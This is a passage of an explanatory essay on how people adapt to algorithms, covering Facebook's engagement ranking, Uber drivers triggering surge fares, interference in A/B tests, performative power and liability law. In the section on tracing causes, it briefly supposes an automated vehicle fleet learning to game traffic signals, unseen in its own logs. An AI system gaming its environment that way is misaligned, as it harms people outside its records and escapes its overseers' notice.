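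This is unusually direct evidence of adaptation, because the participants explain what they did and why. But a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame someone else. Stars and Stripes (2021), which carried a Washington Post article, reports an independent analysis of Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts were more likely to be shared widely after 2018. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018.

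Facebook's report didn't name the party that went from 50 to 80 per cent, and Batorski looked only at official pages, so his analysis doesn't prove that the party's account was wrong. But his analysis does make it risky to treat that account as typical. All the parties faced the same ranking, but at least one of the two biggest did not respond on its main page in the way the simple clickbait explanation predicts.

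American data have a different gap, because they don't show whether the parties changed their tone. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a comparison of local parties' posts. The researchers thought the algorithm change might have doubled total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. They found it hard to be sure of the cause. If the ranking was responsible, it could have amplified Republican posts while both parties kept the same tone.

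News organisations adapted less dramatically than Peretti's email might suggest. *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* (Cornia, Sehl and colleagues, 2018) covers 12 established newspapers and broadcasters in six European countries. Interactions with their Facebook posts fell by 9 per cent on average. Le Monde lost almost a third, while The Times and the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza gained. Organisations that became more active on Facebook generally lost less, although the study could not control for many outside influences.

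Cornia and colleagues also found that each organisation's business model strongly shaped how it used Facebook. A newspaper that sells subscriptions wants readers who will pay, and a long quarrel under a post may not attract them. BuzzFeed had built its business on posts that people would share, so it had more to gain from following the ranking. They did their interviews only a few months after the change, so slower changes in what journalists wrote could have come later.

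Facebook's ranking has little effect on print headlines, so comparing newspapers' online headlines with their print ones helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of the day's news. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had reduced political content in users' feeds, the political slant of American newspapers' online headlines moved closer to that of their print headlines, but the gap in how negative they were did not change. This suggests that the ranking had affected which side online headlines favoured, but it does not support the idea that less political content in feeds makes headlines less negative.

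### How Facebook tried to correct the loop

Facebook's staff noticed the problem early. Hagey and Horwitz quote data scientists who warned that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". In April 2019, one of them proposed reducing the spread of reshared posts among people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author. Another proposal was to remove the boost that posts got when the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on them or share them. The company removed this boost for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content.

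When staff asked to extend the correction to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't want to launch it if it would significantly reduce "meaningful social interactions". Facebook was therefore judging the correction by the same measure that had encouraged the divisive posts. A Reward Report would have added an independent check alongside the main target, such as users' opinions of their feeds. But Facebook already had surveys, complaints and internal memos, and no rule obliged anybody to act on them.

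Facebook did make other corrections. Stars and Stripes reports that the company gradually cut the angry emoji's weight from five points to zero by October 2020. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. In October 2021 the social media manager of Confederation, a far-right Polish party that did well on Facebook, said his party had not noticed much difference. One possible reason is that angry comments could still help a post after the angry emoji stopped counting.

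Facebook's later changes affected news more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in news visibility to the ranking, after adjusting for changes in how much publishers posted. The adjustment matters because publishers also react to the ranking. If they post half as much because fewer people see each article, total views fall by more than the ranking alone would have caused. Showing people less news may weaken the incentive to write divisive articles for Facebook, but it also weakens the incentive to write good ones.

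### Platforms that want creators to react

A platform can also use creators' reactions deliberately, rather than avoid or correct them. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) analyses an advertising-funded platform that does this. Exposure encourages creators to make more content, which attracts more attention. The paper shows that the best algorithm for the platform recommends some content that viewers would be better off skipping, because the exposure keeps its creators working.

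Suppose a platform shows a beginner's video to 1,000 people, each of whom loses the equivalent of one minute of good viewing because they would have enjoyed another video more. If the attention persuades her to make a series that gives 5,000 people one extra minute each, viewers gain 4,000 minutes overall. A recommender that maximised each viewer's immediate enjoyment would not have shown her first video.

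The platform won't necessarily choose what is best for viewers, because it earns money from advertising. Chen and colleagues find that its allocation distorts both what creators make and what people watch. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how real creators respond, but it shows that a designer who tried to eliminate every influence on creators would also eliminate useful ones.

Another way to include creators is to give the recommender a longer planning horizon, so that it accounts for what keeps both creators and viewers on the platform. Gilbert and colleagues describe research along these lines but worry that building creators' strategic decisions into the specification could worsen manipulation that already happens on social media by accident. A recommender that could predict what keeps creators working could encourage promising beginners, or give each of them just enough attention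 to stop her leaving.

### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing companies also rely on people's reactions. When more people want rides than there are drivers available, the company adds a surge fee to the fare. Some passengers then wait, and more drivers come to the area. If this feedback loop works as the designers want, the shortage shrinks and the fee falls.

Drivers can also use the rule to raise their pay. If enough of them switch off their apps, the pricing system detects a shortage and raises the fare. They then log back on and accept passengers before it falls. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use a game with two drivers to work out when this pays. If D is the average number of customers and S is the number of drivers online, the fare is

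p_base when S ≥ D, and p_base + p_max × (D − S)/D when S < D.

Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge fee is $8, and there are 1.5 customers on average. If both drivers stay online, they share the customers at $10 a ride. If one logs off, the fare rises to $10 + $8 × 0.5/1.5 = $12.67. The driver who stayed online is sure of a customer at that fare. The driver who logged off returns to compete for any remaining customers and has a 50% chance of a ride, worth $6.33 on average. If both log off, the fare rises to $18 and they share the customers equally when they return.

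| Average customers | Each, if both stay online | If one logs off: the driver online | If one logs off: the driver who left | Each, if both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $11.33 | $2.27 | $10.80 |
| 1.5 | $7.50 | $12.67 | $6.33 | $13.50 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $13.56 | $10.84 | $16.20 |

With 1.2 customers, a driver earns more by staying online whatever the other driver does, even though both would do better if they logged off together. With 1.5, logging off pays only if the other driver does it too, so agreeing in advance would help. With 1.8, logging off pays whatever the other driver does. Logging off is riskier when passengers quickly give up on expensive rides, because there may be no customer left when the driver returns.

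This loop meets the conditions in Trivedi and colleagues' argument better than most road examples do. Drivers notice the surge fee, can respond to it within minutes and earn more by doing so. Their response also defeats the purpose of the rule, because the fee is meant to end shortages but gives drivers a reason to create them.

Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 28 million Uber price estimates, collected in May and June 2019 on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. They began with Reagan National Airport in Washington, where drivers had reportedly been logging off on purpose. Fares there repeatedly jumped for short periods in the late evening, when traffic was light. The jumps showed no apparent correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes, which the researchers used to estimate demand.

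They then looked for routes with similarly large and frequent jumps, and found them in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. However, the routes in Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surges, and the one in San Francisco had large but infrequent surges. Longer surges at commuting times probably reflected real shortages, because drivers stuck in traffic can't serve as many passengers.

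Schröder and colleagues couldn't see how many drivers were online, and they acknowledge that the price patterns don't prove that drivers caused them. Late at night, when few drivers are about, several might happen to be busy at once and set off a short surge without planning to. The evidence for deliberate action is strongest in Washington, where it includes more than prices. Elsewhere, the researchers think deliberate action is likely because the incentive is the same and prices behave the same way.

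A cap on surge fees followed the reports from Washington. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap is ineffective and could make matters worse if passengers are very sensitive to price. In the simple game above, lowering the maximum fee from $8 to $5 would remove the incentive to log off with 1.5 customers but not with 1.8. They suggest two measures that would make logging off riskier: shared rides, which let the same drivers serve more passengers, and better public transport, which makes it easier for passengers to refuse a high fare.

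The harm falls mainly on passengers, who pay more and wait longer, while the drivers gain. Whether one objects to what the drivers do depends partly on whether the ordinary fare pays them enough, and Schröder and colleagues' price data can't show whether it does.

The game also assumes that drivers receive the whole surge fee. A company could instead use an algorithm to set drivers' pay separately from passengers' fares. Suppose passengers still pay up to $18, but drivers get $10 a ride whatever the fare. With 1.8 customers, a driver who logged off alone would earn $8 on average instead of $9, so she would stay online. This would stop the artificial shortages, but it would also remove the incentive for more drivers to come online during real ones. Drivers could respond by refusing poorly paid trips or working for a competitor. To notice this, researchers would need records of pay offers and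 refusals, because passengers' fares would no longer reflect drivers' pay.

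## Can an effect be traced to the system that caused it?

Schröder and colleagues couldn't prove from prices alone that Uber drivers were creating shortages on purpose. Even a company with all the records may not find the cause. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues warn that as a system behaves more and more optimally, it could erode the norms and laws around it "in ways that are difficult to trace".

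To trace an effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers use a substitute, such as a similar city, an earlier month or a randomly chosen group of users. People's reactions can make all of these comparisons unreliable.

### Why causes get lost

Some effects appear long after their cause. Gilbert and colleagues mention that traffic optimised by automated cars might create food deserts, areas where people can't easily buy fresh food. Suppose a fleet's new routes bypass a grocer, who then loses 2 per cent of her remaining customers each month. After a year she has lost about a fifth of her customers and closes. If the company retrains its cars every week, it will have released about 50 newer versions by then, and a review of the latest version might find nothing wrong.

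The system and the people also change at the same time. Lambert and colleagues note that a learning system's current parameters, stored data and environment all influence one another, which makes it hard to work out why the system succeeded or failed. In the cut-in example, the gap grew from 1 to 1.2 seconds and cut-ins rose from 2 to 2.8 per 100 km. The company's records fit two explanations of this rise. If nothing else changed, the drivers' sensitivity is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the loop gain is 0.4. If drivers also learned to recognise the car that month, and this added 0.4 cut-ins per 100 km regardless of the gap, then the longer gap caused only the other 0.4, so the sensitivity is 2 and the loop gain is 0.2.

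In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues write that small changes in how a system is built can shift its behaviour substantially, and that designers struggle to keep track of these changes at scale. If a platform changed its ranking 50 times a year and each change increased angry comments by 1 per cent, angry comments would rise by 64 per cent over the year. If the platform tested each change with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, no single test would show a clear effect.

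When several systems act on the same people, switching one of them off may show no effect. In the earlier example, a residential street takes 12 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour, and the main road next to it takes 20. If two navigation apps each send 400 cars an hour down the street and the town persuades one to stop, the time on the street falls to 16 minutes. The other app then sends more of its users there until the street again carries 800 cars an hour. The town could conclude that the first app had made no difference, and a test on the second would give the same result, even though the traffic would go away if both apps stopped.

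The harm may also fall on people the system doesn't record. Gilbert and colleagues imagine an automated fleet that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood. It might, for instance, space out its cars so that a sensor keeps their light green. The fleet's logs would show its shorter trips but not a bus passenger waiting at the red light on the side road.

### When a test changes its own comparison group

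Companies usually look for causes with an A/B test, which gives a new rule to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. This works if the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. When it does, researchers call the problem *interference*. Johari, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* that interference biases the results of many experiments in online marketplaces.

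In an invented example, two groups of 100 riders, A and B, share 100 drivers, and each driver can serve one rider. At first, each group gets 50 rides. The company then tests a rule that gives group A priority.

| Situation | Rides for group A | Rides for group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only group A has the rule | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everyone has the rule | 50 | 50 | 100 |

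The company compares group A's 60 rides with group B's 40 and finds a gain of 50 per cent. But group A's ten extra rides are the ten that group B lost, so the test counts them twice. When everyone has priority, it gives no one an advantage, so the true gain is zero.

The company wanted to know the *total average treatment effect*, which compares a world where everyone has the rule with one where nobody does:

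effect = average outcome (everyone treated) − average outcome (nobody treated).

In this example, the effect of the full release is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 rides per person. The test measured 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 because it compared two groups that were treated differently, and that difference will end with the release. With 300 drivers, the test might have been accurate, because a ride for group A would not necessarily have taken one from group B.

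Interference can also hide exo-feedback. Suppose ten drivers dislike the new rule and log off. Group A might then get 54 rides and group B 36. The total has fallen by a tenth, but group A still gets 50 per cent more rides than group B. Because both groups depend on the same drivers, a comparison between them can't show that drivers have left.

### What a better design changed at Airbnb

In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) measured the size of this problem by running two kinds of experiment on Airbnb at once. They sorted listings into clusters of close competitors, using data on which homes people viewed in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned each listing to a higher or lower guest fee. In the rest, they assigned all the listings in a cluster to the same fee. The fees changed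 only for listings by long-standing hosts.

| Experiment | Effect when randomising single listings | Effect when randomising whole clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rather than lower guest fee | −0.207 bookings per listing | −0.142 |
| New price suggestions for hosts | −0.106 | −0.051 (not statistically significant) |

Airbnb multiplied the booking figures by an undisclosed constant, so only their relative sizes can be interpreted. In the fee experiment, the researchers attributed 32.6 per cent of the listing-by-listing estimate to interference. A guest who saw a high fee on one flat could book a similar flat with a low fee, and the test would count that booking as a loss for the high-fee group and a gain for the low-fee group. The true share may be larger, because some competing listings were probably in different clusters. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version,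 *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, so the preprint's exact percentage is best treated as provisional.

The experiment on price suggestions is closer to exo-feedback, because hosts could decide how to respond to a new algorithm. It covered about 4.6 million listings for five weeks in autumn 2018. The researchers estimated that interference accounted for 54 per cent of the listing-by-listing result, give or take 65 percentage points. They would have needed about 3.45 times as many listings for a clear answer. Many hosts didn't follow the suggestions, which diluted any effect. If 4.6 million listings are too few to measure how one group's reactions affect another, most outsiders and smaller companies have little hope of measuring it.

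Clustering listings also does not remove interference between guests. Five weeks is a short time for hosts to change how they run their businesses.

### Randomising cities and periods of time

In the ride example, the company could give the rule to everyone in some cities and to nobody in others. Riders in different cities don't compete for the same drivers, so the company would find 100 rides per city with or without the rule and correctly conclude that the rule adds no rides. If drivers logged off in response to the rule, the company would see that effect too in the cities that had it.

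Comparing whole cities makes the estimate more accurate but less precise. A test in 20 cities has only 20 units to compare, even if millions of riders live in them, so a transport strike in one city could noticeably change the result.

Another option is to switch the rule on and off in the same city. This removes permanent differences between cities, but it works badly if people respond slowly. Suppose a bonus attracts ten extra drivers, who arrive an hour after it starts and leave an hour after it ends. A company that switches it every hour would see 100 rides while the bonus is on and 110 while it is off. It would report a 9 per cent loss, although a permanent bonus would increase rides by 10 per cent. With 12-hour periods, only the first hour of each would be misleading, and the company would find an 8 per cent gain.

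Habits on the road may take months to form. To measure them this way, a company would have to keep each policy in place for months, so it would have only a few periods to compare before it redesigned the car.

### Holding people back and staggering the release

A long-term holdout group keeps the old system while everyone else receives the updates. This suits the platform that makes 50 small ranking changes, because comparing the two groups at the end of the year captures the changes' combined effect on what each user sees and does. The comparison can't show which changes were responsible, and it misses their effects on the world that both groups share.

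In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 new tweets are angry. A platform then introduces a ranking that favours angry tweets, but keeps some users on a chronological feed as a holdout group. Writers notice what does well, and soon 40 of every 100 new tweets are angry. The chronological feed is now 40 per cent angry and the ranked feed is, say, 80 per cent angry, so comparing the two shows an effect of 40 percentage points. But the ranked feed is 60 points angrier than the feed everyone saw before the ranking. The comparison with the holdout group misses the 20 points that come from writers adapting, which is the change that researchers studying exo-feedback want to measure.

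An effect measured through a staggered release can include this kind of adaptation. If automated cars reach one city a year before another, researchers can compare how driving changes in the two cities during that year. Suppose cut-ins rise from 4 to 6 per 100 km in the first city and from 4 to 5 in the second, which has no automated cars yet. If both cities would otherwise have followed the same trend, the cars caused one extra cut-in per 100 km.

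But companies rarely choose cities at random. They may start where the weather is good and the council is friendly, and those places may already have been changing differently from other cities. Drivers in the second city may also react to what they read about the first. The comparison ends when the second city gets its cars, so a company that wants to learn about reactions that develop slowly has to delay some releases, which costs money.

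### Removing parts of the reward

None of these designs shows *which part* of a system caused an effect. To find out, designers can remove one reward term at a time and see what changes. The Reward Reports template has a place for the results, and Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to compare, where applicable, the behaviour that different specifications produce.

If removing a term from the reward makes a behaviour disappear, the behaviour depends on that term. If the behaviour persists, the term may still be enough to cause it by itself. Suppose a quarrelsome post earns 1,200 points from comments and 1,000 from reshares, while a friendly post earns 900 from likes. The quarrelsome post ranks first, and still does if the designers remove either the points for comments or the points for reshares. It drops to second only if they remove both. A reward with ten terms has 1,024 combinations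 to test, so designers have to guess which ones matter.

Removing a term also may not undo what people have learned. A party that has hired a team to write attacks on its opponents may not replace them as soon as a platform changes its weights. A short test could therefore wrongly suggest that the term didn't cause the change in behaviour. Designers can avoid experimenting on the public by retraining in a simulator, but the result shows only how simulated people respond.

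### Measuring a company's power to change people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask how much a company *could* change people's behaviour, which may be easier to establish than what caused a particular change. They define performative power as

P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is a group of participants, such as video creators, and z(u) describes what participant u does now. F is the set of changes the company could make to its algorithm, and z_f(u) is what u would do after change f. The formula averages the distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over all participants, then takes the largest average that any change in F could produce (strictly, the supremum). If one change would lead three creators to lengthen their videos by 0, 2 and 4 minutes, the company's power over video length is at least 2 minutes. An investigator who measures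 the effect of any one change therefore knows that P is at least that large, without knowing what the company is trying to optimise.

Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of 21 per cent on the second slot's average of about 0.023. To extend the result from one viewer to everyone, Hardt and colleagues have to assume no interference, meaning that the adverts one person sees don't affect what others click on. That may be reasonable for adverts, but the ride example shows that the assumption can fail badly when people compete for something scarce.

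The theory also suggests where exo-feedback should be strong. In Hardt and colleagues' model, people put up with more change when a service is much better than the alternatives. A monopolist that can treat each user differently has the most power, while two competitors offering perfect substitutes can have none. A company with little power gains little from steering people.

### An experiment that did not need Google's permission

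Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power on Google's search engine through an experiment run from outside the company. The experiment was prompted by the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had moved competitors down the results and put its own service in prominent boxes. It appealed, arguing partly that the Commission had made methodological errors in analysing the data, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

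The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the user saw them. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the researchers combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks.

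Because the extension chose the arrangement at random, the difference in clicks is good evidence of cause and effect, at least for these volunteers. It measures what people do within a single search, and website owners couldn't respond to the new order because they never saw it. The experiment shows that a company in Google's position can nearly halve the clicks a site gets from a search by moving the site down one place. Like the comparison of Twitter feeds, it shows a motive to adapt to the ranking but doesn't show anyone adapting.

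Performative power also doesn't measure whether anyone is harmed. Hardt and colleagues treat it as a sign of "potential for harm to users", and say that proving actual harm takes further arguments. A search engine that demoted fraudulent shops to protect users would have the same power.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Volunteers' browsers are one of the few sources of data that don't depend on a platform's cooperation. For *Market or Markets?* (2024), 926 Americans installed an extension that recorded their browsing and 271,062 pages of Google results. The extension could detect only the first click on each page, and people who agreed to install it were slightly more likely to trust Google and use it every day. The study only observed people, so it can't separate the effect of Google's ranking from what they would have chosen anyway.

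The EU's Digital Services Act now offers another route. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualified researchers use data that is already publicly accessible. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for access to internal data, if they need it to study systemic risks such as threats to elections. In principle this can include the results of a platform's own A/B tests. Platforms can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets.

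Much of what has come to light under the law so far concerns access itself. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. With internal data, researchers could answer questions that they can't answer with browser extensions, such as whether creators changed their posts after a ranking change. But if a platform made the change for all users at once, researchers will have records without a good comparison.

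The main American rule on automated cars is a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, that requires companies to report certain crashes. The agency publishes the reports, which give the public a record of individual crashes across competing fleets. They don't give the distance each fleet has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. They also leave out most of what matters for exo-feedback, including cut-ins that end safely, pedestrians who step out more boldly and commuters who now take another road. The evidence on cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars came from recordings the company chose to release.

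### Who should answer for an effect that nobody can trace

Suppose buses on the side road wait 20 seconds longer after an automated fleet arrives, and nobody can prove why. Gilbert and colleagues list several parties who might be at fault if the fleet has learned to game the signals. The designers may have failed to document the behaviour, the city's planners may have approved the fleet despite a warning, or the fleet's managers may have hidden the warning from the planners.

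The white paper compares two legal standards. Under *negligence*, designers are at fault only if they acted irresponsibly when they could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Under *strict liability*, the producer is responsible even if it meant no harm. Strict liability spares the bus passengers from proving carelessness, but they would normally still have to prove that the fleet caused the delay, which they can't do if the effect is untraceable.

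The argument for holding the operator responsible is that the operator, unlike the passengers, could have found out whether its system caused the delays. It chose the policy and the release date, and it holds the logs. It could have measured bus delays before the release or started on one side of the city. If courts always rule for the operator when evidence is missing, companies also have a reason not to collect any. Negligence law can make this worse, because a company that writes an honest forecast in a Reward Report is easier to sue than one that never tried to predict the effects.

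Operators can reply that the buses might be late because of roadworks, new housing or a competitor's fleet. A rule that held them liable for every change after their arrival would make them pay for harm they didn't cause. Lawyers would pursue whichever company had the most money, and an operator whose fleet would make roads safer overall might stay away. The two navigation apps raise a further difficulty, because removing either one alone would not have changed the traffic.

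Courts have dealt with a related problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California let them claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills their mothers took. A court could divide responsibility between the navigation apps in the same way, according to how many cars each sends down the street. But the women could name the drug they said had injured them, while nobody knows whether an automated system had anything to do with the late buses.

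The EU has moved some of the burden of proof to producers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a producer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a link is likely. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and loss of data, but not harms such as a late bus or a more hostile election.

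The presumption is fairest where the operator could easily have settled the question. The fleet's managers could stop their cars from using that junction in alternate weeks and let the city time the buses. If they refuse, a court has good reason to suspect that they expected a bad result. The grocer's closure is harder to trace, because somebody would have had to count her customers before the fleet arrived and keep comparable streets free of it for a year. If nobody did, she bears the loss unless the law assigns it to the operator or the city pays.
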